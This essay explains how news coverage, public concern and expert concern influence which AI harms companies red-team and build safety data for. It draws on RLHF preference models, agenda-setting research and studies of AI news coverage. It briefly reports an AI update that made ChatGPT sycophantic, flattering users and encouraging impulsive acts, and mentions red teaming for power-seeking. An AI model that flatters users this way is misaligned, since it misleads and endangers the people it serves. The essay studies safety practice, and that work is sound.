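# How public attention affects which AI harms are red-teamed and trained against

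## What safety data are and who chooses the harms in them

Safety data are the prompts, answers and labels that developers use to test an AI model for harmful behaviour or to train that behaviour out of it. Many of them concern language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text how to continue or answer what a person types. These models have so many uses that no one could write tests for every harm they might do. A model may reveal a home address, get the dose of a medicine wrong, treat speakers of one dialect worse than speakers of another, or help someone build a weapon. Companies and researchers therefore write many examples for some harms and few or none for others. Their choice affects which failures a company finds before release and which its users find afterwards.

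### From a bad answer to a training example

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes an example in which a user, many messages into a conversation, writes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and begs to know how to make it stop. A dangerous answer would agree that the aircraft are targeting the user, and might suggest ways to fight back. The answer OpenAI wants takes the fear seriously, says plainly that no aircraft can insert thoughts, offers a few calming exercises and gives a crisis line number.

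Somebody has to notice the first answer before a company can train a chatbot towards the second. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, name user complaints and critical press coverage as two drivers of AI model testing, as they once were of content moderation on social media. A company can also search its own records, though OpenAI describes conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as extremely rare and therefore hard to measure. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", but that description is too general to use as a training example.

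OpenAI describes five steps in this process. Staff map out the types of harm that might occur, then begin to measure them using tests, real conversations and research on users. Outside clinicians and safety experts review the definitions. Engineers then change the product and post-train the model, which means training it further, after its initial training on text, to shape how it answers. Finally, staff measure again and adjust. Along the way, clinicians write ideal answers to difficult prompts and rate the model's answers. By the end, a message like the one about the aircraft has become an entry in a dataset, with a prompt, one or more answers and somebody's judgement of them.

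People who build safety data file entries under harm categories, such as self-harm or privacy. A taxonomy is a structured list of these categories, though OpenAI also uses the word for its detailed guides that describe a kind of sensitive conversation and good and bad ways to answer it. An annotator is someone a company pays or asks to judge which answers are harmful or which are better. Annotators include the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers and crowdworkers with no special training.

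### How a labelled pair of answers changes a model

Annotators often judge by comparison. An annotator reads the message about the aircraft and two possible answers, then marks the calming one as "chosen" and the one that confirms the fear as "rejected". Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators work this way because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label only ranks the two answers against each other, so the chosen one may still be poor.

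Engineers then train a second model on many such pairs. This is the preference model, which Lambert and most engineers call a reward model. It takes in a prompt with an answer and returns a single number, the score. If the chosen answer scores $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, the preference model in effect predicts that an annotator will prefer the chosen answer with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

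The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose that early in training the calming answer, which the annotator chose, scores 0.2 and the fearful one scores 1.2. The gap is −1, so the formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of about 0.27. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.31 here, and training adjusts the preference model's internal numbers to reduce it. Once the calming answer leads by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the penalty falls to 0.13.

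In the next stage, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers repeat this over many prompts, and nobody writes a rule about aircraft at any stage.

The penalty in the preference model's training is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so a harm that appears in no pair adds nothing to it. The preference model still scores answers about that harm, but those scores depend on what it learned from other subjects. This learning often carries over, and Lambert writes that training on preferences generalises across subjects far better than training on model answers alone. But a company that relies on this is hoping for an effect it did not train for directly.

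How engineers collect the pairs can narrow the data further. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes separate preference models for safety and helpfulness. Expert annotators labelled the safety pairs for violations, and these pairs consisted of adversarial prompts and answers with harmful intent. The user who fears the aircraft has no harmful intent, so a dataset collected this way might well include nobody like them.

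### Testing for a harm and training against it

Unlike training, testing does not change the model, so a company that tests for a harm but never trains against it knows about a failure that its users still encounter. A company that trains against a harm without testing for it does not know whether the training worked.

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which allows people to compare models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the two by their inputs, since a red teamer changes tactics in response to what the model does, whereas every model that takes a benchmark gets the same questions.

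Red teaming often supplies the questions for later fixed tests. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of DALL-E 3, an image generator. Red teamers with open-ended instructions found gaps around misleading images, sexual images and images of self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red teamers' own, and turned the result into an automatic test. The procedure is meant to be repeatable with little effort, but the contents of a much larger test can then depend on what a few people thought of trying in the first weeks.

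A prompt can be used to test a model or to train it, but using it for both makes the test unreliable, because a good score may only reflect training on that prompt. Engineers call this contamination and look for it by searching the training data for text that matches the test. Companies therefore have a reason to write separate examples of each harm for training and testing, which roughly doubles the work for any harm they decide to address.

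A score also means different things in different tests. OpenAI picks the conversations in its mental health tests because they are likely to draw out bad answers, so the failure rate on them is a poor measure of how often ordinary users get one. Tests also differ in whether a bad result can block a launch. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could do so at that time dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for false statements and deception more to track progress, so a bad result on those could have no consequence.

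### Four points at which a harm can drop out

A harm is left out of the finished data if nobody notices it, the company does not prioritise it, nobody writes or recognises examples of it, or none of the dataset's categories covers it.

Which harms get noticed depends on who is looking for them. Social media companies at first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content. Gillespie and colleagues write that these people found some kinds of harm obvious but failed to recognise others, including much of what women and minorities faced. They warn that AI companies could repeat the mistake. This is an argument from analogy, and they acknowledge that outsiders have little empirical knowledge of what commercial red teams leave out. Another reason to expect gaps is that some victims don't know they have been harmed. For example, a job applicant whom a model ranks lower because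 of their dialect never sees the ranking, so they have nothing to complain about.

Ahmad and colleagues write that a company's internal teams generally make the first choice of areas to test, since they know the early results and what the new model will probably be able to do. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. OpenAI's top priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, the company was more concerned with misinformation and bias in images.

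A harm may be widely known and still be missing from a company's safety tests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. The company began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI later said that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while and that its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

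Once a harm has priority, people still have to write prompts that elicit it and recognize when the answer is bad. Gillespie and colleagues describe an early project at Anthropic, another AI company, in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers did both jobs after being told to "make the AI behave badly". This method will find insults and recipes for explosives, but it is less likely to find an answer that warmly supports a manic person's plan to give up sleep, because such an answer looks kind to most readers. Hiring people with the right expertise costs money, as does any human judgement. Lambert estimates that collecting preference data properly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions.

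Red teamers can find a harm that the existing categories don't cover. Ahmad and colleagues write that after a round of red teaming, OpenAI staff determine which findings fall under an existing policy. If no policy applies, they have to decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. They acted when red teamers found that a speaking version of GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. The need for a new rule is probably obvious when a finding is that eerie. Staff might put duller findings under the nearest existing category, or under none.

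The case of the user with the aircraft shows how long such a gap can last. OpenAI had long included suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests for new models, but it did not say until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as a delusion about aircraft. A scheme that sorts single messages can also miss a danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new policies and training for requests that look ordinary on their own but alarming in light of the earlier messages.

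Red teamers commonly record each finding under a category. The list of categories then affects what they notice the next time, since people who work from a list of ten will presumably look hardest for those ten kinds of harm.

### Three kinds of concern, and the question they raise

Attention could act at any of the four points, and it can mean media salience, public concern or expert concern. Media salience is how prominent a harm is in the news at a given time, which researchers can measure by counting stories. Public concern is how much a harm worries people in general, which researchers can measure with surveys. Expert concern is how likely and how serious a harm seems to those who study it or deal with its victims. The news can influence public concern through agenda-setting, in which the amount of media coverage an issue gets changes how important people think it is. The three can still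 differ. For example, a lawsuit with a named victim may get heavy coverage for a week and hardly change survey results, while specialists may worry for years about a danger that few reporters have covered.

News coverage, public concern and expert concern also reach a company by different routes. News coverage threatens the company's reputation and may bring in politicians. Public concern shows up in complaints and lost customers. Expert concern comes through the people the company hires or consults, so it depends a good deal on which experts the company chooses. Saying that attention shaped a dataset is therefore not very informative without saying whose attention it was and how it reached the company.

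Public attention seems to be one of several influences on which harms get safety data. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) write that current red teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or reflect prominent public controversies. This is their reading of earlier research, and they did not measure how much each factor contributes.

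The rival explanations predict different patterns of testing. If public attention determines which harms are tested, new tests should follow bursts of news coverage, whether or not the harm has become more common. If severity does, companies should have tests for the gravest dangers before anything has gone wrong, as OpenAI does for biological weapons and cyberattacks. If law does, tests should appear around the date a legal duty takes effect and follow the statute's wording. If cost and ease of testing do, companies should favour harms that a single typed question can reveal and a computer can score, regardless of how much anyone worries about them.

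In real cases, these explanations usually overlap. A death is a severe harm, and it can make the news and lead to a lawsuit and then a new law within a year or two. A company that then adds a test has four reasons for doing so. The order of events helps to tell them apart. The coverage ratio, which compares a harm's share of the safety data with its share of the estimated damage, also helps, because a harm with many headlines and a modest toll should have a quite different ratio under the first explanation than under the second.

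## How issues gain and lose public attention

By the time companies began red-teaming chatbots, researchers had spent about fifty years studying why some problems worry the public and others don't. They worked mostly on elections, crime, pollution and natural disasters, for which news archives and opinion polls go back decades. Their theories give fairly specific predictions about which harms will attract attention and for how long.

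### News coverage and the public's priorities

McCombs and Shaw gave agenda-setting its name in a small study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided whom to support. Each voter named the two or three main things that the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw collected stories from the nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. They sorted the stories and the voters' answers into the same 15 categories, and separated major stories from minor ones. A television story counted as major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the top three stories.

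They then compared how much coverage each issue got with how often voters named it. The correlation was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The study's tables list only five issues, among them foreign policy and civil rights, so each correlation presumably rests on about five points, which makes the high values less impressive. In a later review, McCombs writes that most comparisons of this kind give correlations of 0.5 or more, and mentions one of 0.78 for the 1960s as a whole. These figures are probably a better guide to the usual strength of the relationship.

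In the Chapel Hill study, McCombs and Shaw also compared the priorities of voters who leaned towards a candidate with news about their own side and with the news as a whole. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' priorities matched the news as a whole more closely, so they seem to have picked up a ranking of issues even from stories about candidates they didn't favour. McCombs and Shaw quote Bernard Cohen, who wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

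A correlation between news coverage and public concern can't show which causes the other. Editors may print what already worries their readers, or an event such as a war may worry both groups. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their figures did not prove that coverage shaped voters' concerns, but they answered both objections. They argued that voters have hardly any way to react to the events of a national campaign except through the news, since few see it first hand. They also argued that the outlets had little reason to tailor their coverage to Chapel Hill, since five of the nine were national and none of the other four came from the town. This second argument is weaker, because people in Chapel Hill may well have worried about the same things as readers elsewhere.

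### An experiment with the timing of news

Changing news coverage at random would test whether it affects public attention, but editors do not normally allow this. For *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) spent nearly five years persuading editors to agree. They recruited 48 mostly small US outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment.

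For each trial, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate. Two to five outlets then agreed on a subject within that area, and each prepared a story. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly selected one for publishing the stories. In the other week, the outlets operated as usual. The researchers ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

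About three additional articles, on average, were enough to raise the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area by 19.4% on the first day, or about 4,400 posts. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume. The effect shrank each day and had roughly vanished by the sixth. The number of different people posting rose by 23.9% on the first day, so the increase did not come only from the same people posting more.

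Because the publication date was random, neither outside events nor readers' existing worries can explain the result. The experiment does not directly test agenda-setting in the strict sense, since a person can post about water policy without ranking it any higher among their concerns. It also excluded breaking news, because each story had to be one that could wait until its assigned week, and most of the trials ran in quiet news periods. Bigger stories may have much bigger effects. King and colleagues looked informally at a New York Times report on fracking and drinking water, which appeared when little else on the subject was in the news. Discussion of water quality and related issues rose by more than 300% for a day.

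People's views on what should be done about an issue seem harder to change. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity. Each had more than 3,000 participants, randomly assigned to true or false news. The stories had large effects on people's factual beliefs but about zero effect on their political attitudes and policy preferences, at least in the short term. A burst of stories about some AI harm might therefore get people talking and teach them a few facts without creating demand for any particular remedy, which would leave a company under that sort of pressure a good deal of freedom in how it responds.

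### Causes of death and their share of the news

News coverage can distort priorities because it does not follow severity. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares how many people in the United States died from each of 15 causes in 2023 with how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website mentioned each cause. These causes accounted for about 76% of all US deaths that year. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths in the group but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. Coverage was similar across the three outlets despite their sharp political differences.

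The comparison uses a ratio for each cause:

$$\text{overrepresentation} = \frac{\text{share of articles}}{\text{share of deaths}}$$

In the New York Times, the ratio was 43 for homicide and more than 18,000 for terrorism. The terrorism ratio is unstable because its denominator is tiny. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, about 0.0007% of the deaths in the comparison, so a ratio of 18,000 means it received roughly an eighth of the articles. Had it killed 32 people and received the same coverage, the ratio would have been half as large. The coverage ratio for safety data will be similarly unstable when a harm is very rare.

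Nieman Lab (2019) reported on an earlier comparison by Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, who found that homicide was overrepresented by a factor of about 31 and terrorism by a factor of about 3,900 in the New York Times and the Guardian. The newer figures are higher, but they come from different outlets and years, so the increase is poor evidence that the news has become more skewed. Both comparisons found the same kinds of death to be the most overrepresented and the most underrepresented.

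Newspapers have good reasons not to cover causes of death in proportion to how many people they kill. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so proportional coverage would mean printing much the same headline each morning. Readers are also more likely to click on a story about a murder than one about kidney disease, according to Our World in Data. And an event's importance depends on more than the number of deaths. A murder calls for an arrest and a trial, and a terrorist attack can start a war.

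People seem to mistake the frequency of news stories for the frequency of events. The violent crime rate in the United States has fallen a lot since the 1990s, yet in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than a year earlier. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 33% of people who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely got it. Some of that gap may exist because frightened people look for crime news.

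### Why attention comes late and fades early

Attention also changes when the underlying problem does not. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" that domestic problems in the United States typically follow. At first, some experts are alarmed but the public is not interested, even though conditions are usually at their worst in this period. Then a dramatic event makes the public both alarmed about the problem and confident that it can be fixed soon. Scientists' warnings about global warming, for example, got little public attention in the United States until the extreme heat and drought of the summer of 1988.

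Next, people gradually learn that a solution would require sacrifices from them. Downs thought this was the turning point, because many social problems come from arrangements that benefit a large number of people. For example, drivers cause congestion and smog, but they like having cars. Some people become discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject and others get bored. By then, another issue is usually entering its own period of alarm. The old one gets less attention, though it may attract interest again from time to time.

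Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, through arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they are not exciting to watch, or no longer are. A hiring model that ranks applicants lower because of their dialect fits this description fairly well. Most people never face the problem, employers save money by using the model, and a ranking is not exciting to watch. If a scandal drew public attention to such a case, Downs would expect interest to fade once the cost of fixing it became clear.

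The effects of public attention can outlast it, however. The US government set up the Office of Economic Opportunity during its "War on Poverty" in the 1960s, and the office still existed in 1972, although poverty had faded as a public issue. Downs concluded that problems which have been through the cycle almost always get more attention and effort afterwards than problems the public never discovered. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of the theory on US federal organisations, found that their activity peaked with public concern or just after it. An AI safety test could similarly outlast the headlines that prompted it, since keeping a test usually takes less effort than building one.

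The cycle describes some issues better than others. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, objected that theories of how problems become public issues mostly describe the first brief burst of coverage and neglect coverage that continues. An issue can stay in the news because new events renew interest in it, or because reporters connect it with other issues they are already covering. Interest in a particular AI harm could therefore last longer than a year.

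### How alarm spreads

Downs says little about how a dramatic event turns into widespread alarm, but Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe a mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. It builds on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. Each person who talks about a danger gives others an example to think of, which makes the danger seem more plausible, so more people talk about it. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

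One reason concern spreads is that people who know little about a risk may reasonably learn from what others appear to believe, which can produce an informational cascade. A simple model shows how this can go wrong. People take turns saying whether a chemical is dangerous. They start from even odds, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The first two both say that it is dangerous. The third person's clue points to safety, but two clues against one make the odds of danger 2 to 1, so this person agrees with the others. The third person would have agreed whatever their own clue was, so the fourth learns nothing from that agreement and faces the same choice. If the chemical is in fact safe, the first two people will both have misleading clues one time in nine, and everybody after them will then make the same mistake, although nobody has reasoned badly.

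The other motive is reputation. People who privately doubt the danger may repeat the common view, or keep quiet, to avoid disapproval. In real cascades, the two motives usually reinforce each other. When a company announces a new safety test after a scandal, its staff may have learned from the scandal that the harm is more serious than they thought, or they may only fear looking careless. Outsiders can't tell which from the announcement, but the motive matters because a company that only wants to protect its reputation has less reason to make the test a good one.

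Activists, companies and officials sometimes try to start cascades on purpose, and Kuran and Sunstein call these people availability entrepreneurs. Their campaigns can do a lot of good by forcing debate about long-neglected problems, but they can also lead to wasteful laws. Kuran and Sunstein count the alarm over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State on the site of an old chemical dump, among the costly errors. They wanted to insulate civil servants more from sudden public demands and give the public an easily accessible database of scientific information about risks.

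Campaigners cannot start a cascade at will. Nisbet (2006) writes that the environmentalist Larry Bohlen thought a major media controversy over genetically modified crops might take power away from the industry. But plant biotechnology remained much less controversial in the United States than in the rest of the world. Anyone who studies only the alarms that spread will overestimate how easily a campaign can put a harm on the agenda.

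### Competition for limited space

An issue can also lose attention because other issues compete for it. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource for which problems and their promoters compete. They compete in "public arenas", such as the news media, each of which has a limited carrying capacity. McCombs and Shaw had noted that a newspaper used only about 15% of the material available to it on any given day. Success in one arena helps in the others, as when a newspaper investigation leads to a hearing in Congress, which reporters then cover. A problem needs continuing drama to stay in an arena, so its promoters keep redefining it. Hudson, in *Celebrity status*, quotes Geels and Penna's summary of the resulting hierarchy, in which a few problems become celebrities, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive,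 and most remain on the margins.

Competition for public attention may affect how much aid a disaster receives. In late 1999, a cyclone struck Orissa, a state in eastern India, killing at least 10,000 people and affecting 12.6 million. Three months later, floods in Mozambique killed about 800 people and displaced about 1.5 million. According to Forced Migration Review, a sample of television stations and newspapers gave Mozambique five times as much coverage, and it received seven times as much aid. The coverage may have increased the aid, but differences in access could explain both gaps. Reporters in Orissa were confined to the state capital for days because the affected areas were off limits, while reporters in Mozambique had help reaching the disaster zone. Aid workers may also have had more trouble reaching the affected areas in Orissa.

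Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, found a way to separate the effect of news coverage on relief from the effect of a disaster's severity. They studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, which together killed nearly 63,000 people a year. Some coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Games take up time on the evening news, but they do not make an earthquake less deadly or its survivors easier to reach. If coverage had no influence on relief, a disaster during the Olympics should have been as likely to receive US help as a similar one at any other time. They found that relief did depend on what else was in the news.

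Economists call an outside influence like the Olympics an instrument, and they can use it to estimate the size of an effect. In an invented example, television covers 20% of disasters and the government sends relief to 18% in ordinary weeks, but both figures are 15% during the Games. Coverage falls by 5 percentage points and relief by 3. If the Games affect relief only through coverage, six of every ten disasters that lose coverage lose relief as a result. That assumption may be wrong, because the Games could also distract officials. Eisensee and Strömberg argue that lost news coverage is the only plausible explanation, and the distraction would have to be severe to stop an aid agency from doing its ordinary work.

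The type of disaster affects whether it makes the news. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?* reports an estimate that a food shortage must kill nearly 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on US television news. A volcano erupts on a particular day and can be filmed, while a famine kills slowly over a wide area and often has no obvious first day.

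### Institutions that ignore warnings and then overreact

The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner apply the idea of limited attention to governments. Agencies, lobbyists, researchers and journalists supply far more information than officials can use, so the difficulty is deciding what to take seriously. Officials mostly cope by sticking to existing policy and discounting new warnings. When a crisis forces leaders to address the subject, the neglected warnings suddenly seem relevant, and the government may do far more than the crisis alone would justify. Policy therefore stays stable for long periods and occasionally changes sharply, a pattern Jones and Baumgartner call punctuated equilibrium.

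Policy changes in large lurches partly because agencies wait to act until a problem has built up. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a month, and an agency acts only once its policy is 12 units behind. The agency does nothing for 11 months, then in the twelfth makes a change 12 times as large as that month's growth alone would require. This happens even if nobody panics, and any alarm among the public or politicians would make the change larger.

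The size of the lurches should depend on how hard it is to act. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* sets out the hypothesis that decisions reflect the public's priorities more clearly when there is little institutional friction, meaning few obstacles between wanting a change and making it. A US federal law normally needs majorities in two chambers and the president's signature, while a company can add a safety test once a few managers agree. Public concern should therefore change a company's tests sooner than it changes the law, with fewer people checking whether the concern is justified.

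### Who sets the media's agenda, and whether there is still one

Public attention often starts outside the news, although several of these accounts treat the news as its source. Politicians hold press conferences, companies announce products, and lawyers file complaints that reporters then summarise. Even McCombs and Shaw thought that the coverage they measured reflected the candidates' own emphasis to a considerable degree. The news-timing experiment partly answers this objection by showing that publication has an effect whatever prompted the story, but it cannot show how often the media act independently. If an AI company adds a test after a family's lawsuit against it makes headlines, the company might have added the same test without the coverage.

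The effect of news coverage also varies by issue. People learn about rising prices by shopping, so the news adds less to what they know about prices than it does about a distant war. Researchers call issues that people meet in daily life obtrusive. By this reasoning, coverage should influence public concern least for AI faults that users see themselves, such as a chatbot making up facts, and most for harms that hardly anyone has encountered, such as help with making a weapon. The effect can also vary by outlet. In Chapel Hill, the correlation between voters' priorities and major stories was 0.96 for the New York Times and 0.30 for Newsweek.

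A more recent objection is that people need to get the same news to share an agenda. Nine outlets supplied nearly all of Chapel Hill's news in 1968, whereas two neighbours today may have no source in common. Some evidence suggests that this matters less than one would expect. King and colleagues detected no difference in how their stories affected Democrats and Republicans, men and women, or people in different regions of the country, and the comparison of causes of death found similar coverage at Fox News and the New York Times. But the experiment ended in March 2016 and covered only people who posted on Twitter, while the comparison measured what outlets published, not what any particular reader saw. Somebody who gets the news from short videos may see very little of either outlet. The shared agenda has probably weakened, and a company that closely follows one platform could mistake the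 worries of that platform's users for those of the public.

### Predictions for a fixed budget of attention

A red team has limited hours, just as a newspaper has limited pages. Suppose a company spreads 1,000 hours evenly over ten harms. If it responds to headlines about one harm by raising that harm's share from 100 hours to 300, the other nine lose about 22 hours each.

AI harms are likely to gain public attention when they are sudden and vivid and have victims a reporter can name. The death of one chatbot user fits this description. Slightly worse medical advice for millions of people does not, even if it kills far more of them, because nobody can say which deaths it caused. Like famine and heart disease, this kind of harm is likely to get less attention than its toll justifies, and therefore less testing.

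Any burst of new tests that follows heavy coverage should end as interest fades. If Downs is right about what remains after attention fades, the tests, staff and harm categories added during the burst should mostly stay in place. Several years later, a harm that once made headlines should still have more safety data than an equally serious one that never did.

Displacement, where testing for one harm takes time from testing for others, is harder to check because it depends on whether the budget is fixed. A worried company may hire more red teamers without cutting other tests. If it doesn't, it has to take the hours from other tests, and managers will find it easiest to cut those for harms that no journalist, regulator or organised group of victims is asking about.

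## Which AI harms the news covers

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) counted the AI harms that news outlets in 27 countries wrote about. Half of the articles that mentioned a harm dealt with broad social risks such as job losses and political deception. About one in twelve covered violent, sexual and hateful content, which often has obvious victims. These results only partly fit the pattern of crime and disaster news, in which sudden harms with nameable victims dominate.

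### From 1.2 million articles to 16,312

The researchers searched GDELT, an index of online news from around the world, for 41 terms such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". This gave them the addresses of 1,218,058 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. They kept only articles from national news outlets, mainly to exclude company and technical blogs, which reduced the total to 235,636. They then kept only outlets that Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates news sources, had placed somewhere between left and right, and 163,314 articles remained. About three-quarters of the downloads failed because of paywalls and missing pages, so they had the text of 42,853 articles.

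GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, did most of the reading. It picked out 32,439 articles that described an effect of AI, good or bad, and summarised each negative effect in one sentence. It found negative effects in 16,312 articles and wrote 47,731 summaries, about three per article.

Two of the researchers sorted a random sample of 1,060 summaries by hand. They started from a taxonomy that other researchers had compiled from eight government and 16 company policies. It had no category for many of the harms in the news, so they added 16 categories, including mental and emotional harm, overreliance on AI, environmental damage and threats to human existence. This is some evidence that official lists of harms had gaps that people could have identified by reading the news regularly.

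GPT-4o then sorted the remaining summaries. The researchers grouped the categories under 12 broad headings, but analysed only the six for which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the examples in the hand-sorted sample.

| Harm category | Share of articles | Precision | Recall | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | 0.69 | 0.82 | 19% |
| Legal and rights (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% | 0.67 | 0.77 | 15% |
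| Cognitive (overreliance, mental health, loss of human contact) | 14.2% | 0.65 | 0.77 | 18% |
| Content safety (hate, violence, sexual content) | 8.3% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 21% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 27% |
| Environmental (energy, water, mining) | 1.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The shares add up to 115% because one article can count in several categories. For example, an article on voice cloning might mention lost work for actors and the theft of people's voices, and so count as both societal and legal. An article that mentions four societal harms still counts only once as societal. Each share is therefore the percentage of articles that mention that kind of harm at all, whether as the main subject or in passing.

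### How far to trust the shares

Precision is the proportion of GPT-4o's labels that matched the researchers' own. Recall is the proportion of the researchers' labels that GPT-4o reproduced. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The macro F1, which is the unweighted average of these scores over all the categories, was 0.60 out of 1. That is poor, but it includes the categories the researchers left out because GPT-4o did badly on them. The average over the six categories in the table is about 0.77. The researchers also checked GPT-4o's mistakes and judged that it had put only 155 of the 1,060 summaries in an irrelevant category. In most other disagreements, GPT-4o had picked a different but plausible category.

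The researchers judged that 97 of the 1,060 summaries described no negative effect of AI, but GPT-4o identified only about five of these. It presumably assigned most of the others to harm categories, inflating their counts.

Dividing recall by precision shows how far GPT-4o's count for each category is from the researchers' count, and the last column of the table gives the result. For example, the researchers labelled 299 summaries as societal. GPT-4o found 82% of them, or about 245, but these made up only 69% of the summaries it labelled societal. It therefore used the label about 355 times, 19% more often than the researchers did. Since the overcounts for the five largest categories are fairly similar, the order of the six probably holds. The correction is rough because it is based on summaries, while the published shares count articles.

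The missing categories affect the ranking more. System and operational risks, which include security holes and poor performance, made up 129 of the hand-sorted summaries, more than twice as many as cognitive harms. GPT-4o found only about half of them, so the researchers dropped the category. The published shares therefore place cognitive harms third, although faulty and insecure systems probably got more news coverage.

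The sample has gaps too. American outlets supplied 43% of the downloaded articles and Latin American outlets supplied none. Germany contributed 253 articles and the United Kingdom 4,846, so "Europe" here mostly means Britain and Ireland. The sample also excludes articles behind paywalls, which may have emphasised different harms.

For *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), three native speakers read 74 opinion articles about AI from Swedish newspapers. From 2022 onwards, the articles put more emphasis on concrete, short-term risks. The sample is small, but this fits the low share for existential risk in the English-language count. Academics wrote 31 of the articles and politicians 14, so experts seem to have had a fairly direct way to raise their concerns in the Swedish press.

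### Differences between regions and between outlets

Societal harms were the most common type in the news articles, followed by legal harms, in each of the six regions Allaham and colleagues compared. Societal harms appeared in 55.6% of African articles and 43.0% of Middle Eastern ones. Content safety ranged from 6.2% of articles in Asia to 15.6% in the Middle East, and legal harms from 29.5% in Asia to 38.3% in Oceania. Some of the regional labels are misleading, since about 92% of the Middle Eastern articles the researchers downloaded came from Israel.

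Outlets on the political left and right mentioned most kinds of harm more often than outlets that Media Bias Fact Check rated least biased. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from the right and 6.8% from the left, while environmental harm appeared in 0.7% from the right and 2.4% from the left. The more extreme regional figures are based on few articles. For instance, 23.1% of articles from right-wing outlets in Oceania mentioned existential risk, but the sample included hardly any such outlets.

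The same three researchers later repeated the analysis with better sorting in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They analysed 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, using the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier taxonomies. GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted summaries. The study used the same news index and period as the first, so it is much more a test of the sorting than of the sample.

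In the six countries combined, socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared most often, in 36% of articles, followed by malicious use, in 33%. Discrimination and toxicity, failures of AI systems, and misinformation each appeared in 19% or 20%, and privacy and security in 15%. Harms from the way people interact with AI, such as overreliance and unsafe emotional attachment, appeared least often, in 9.3%.

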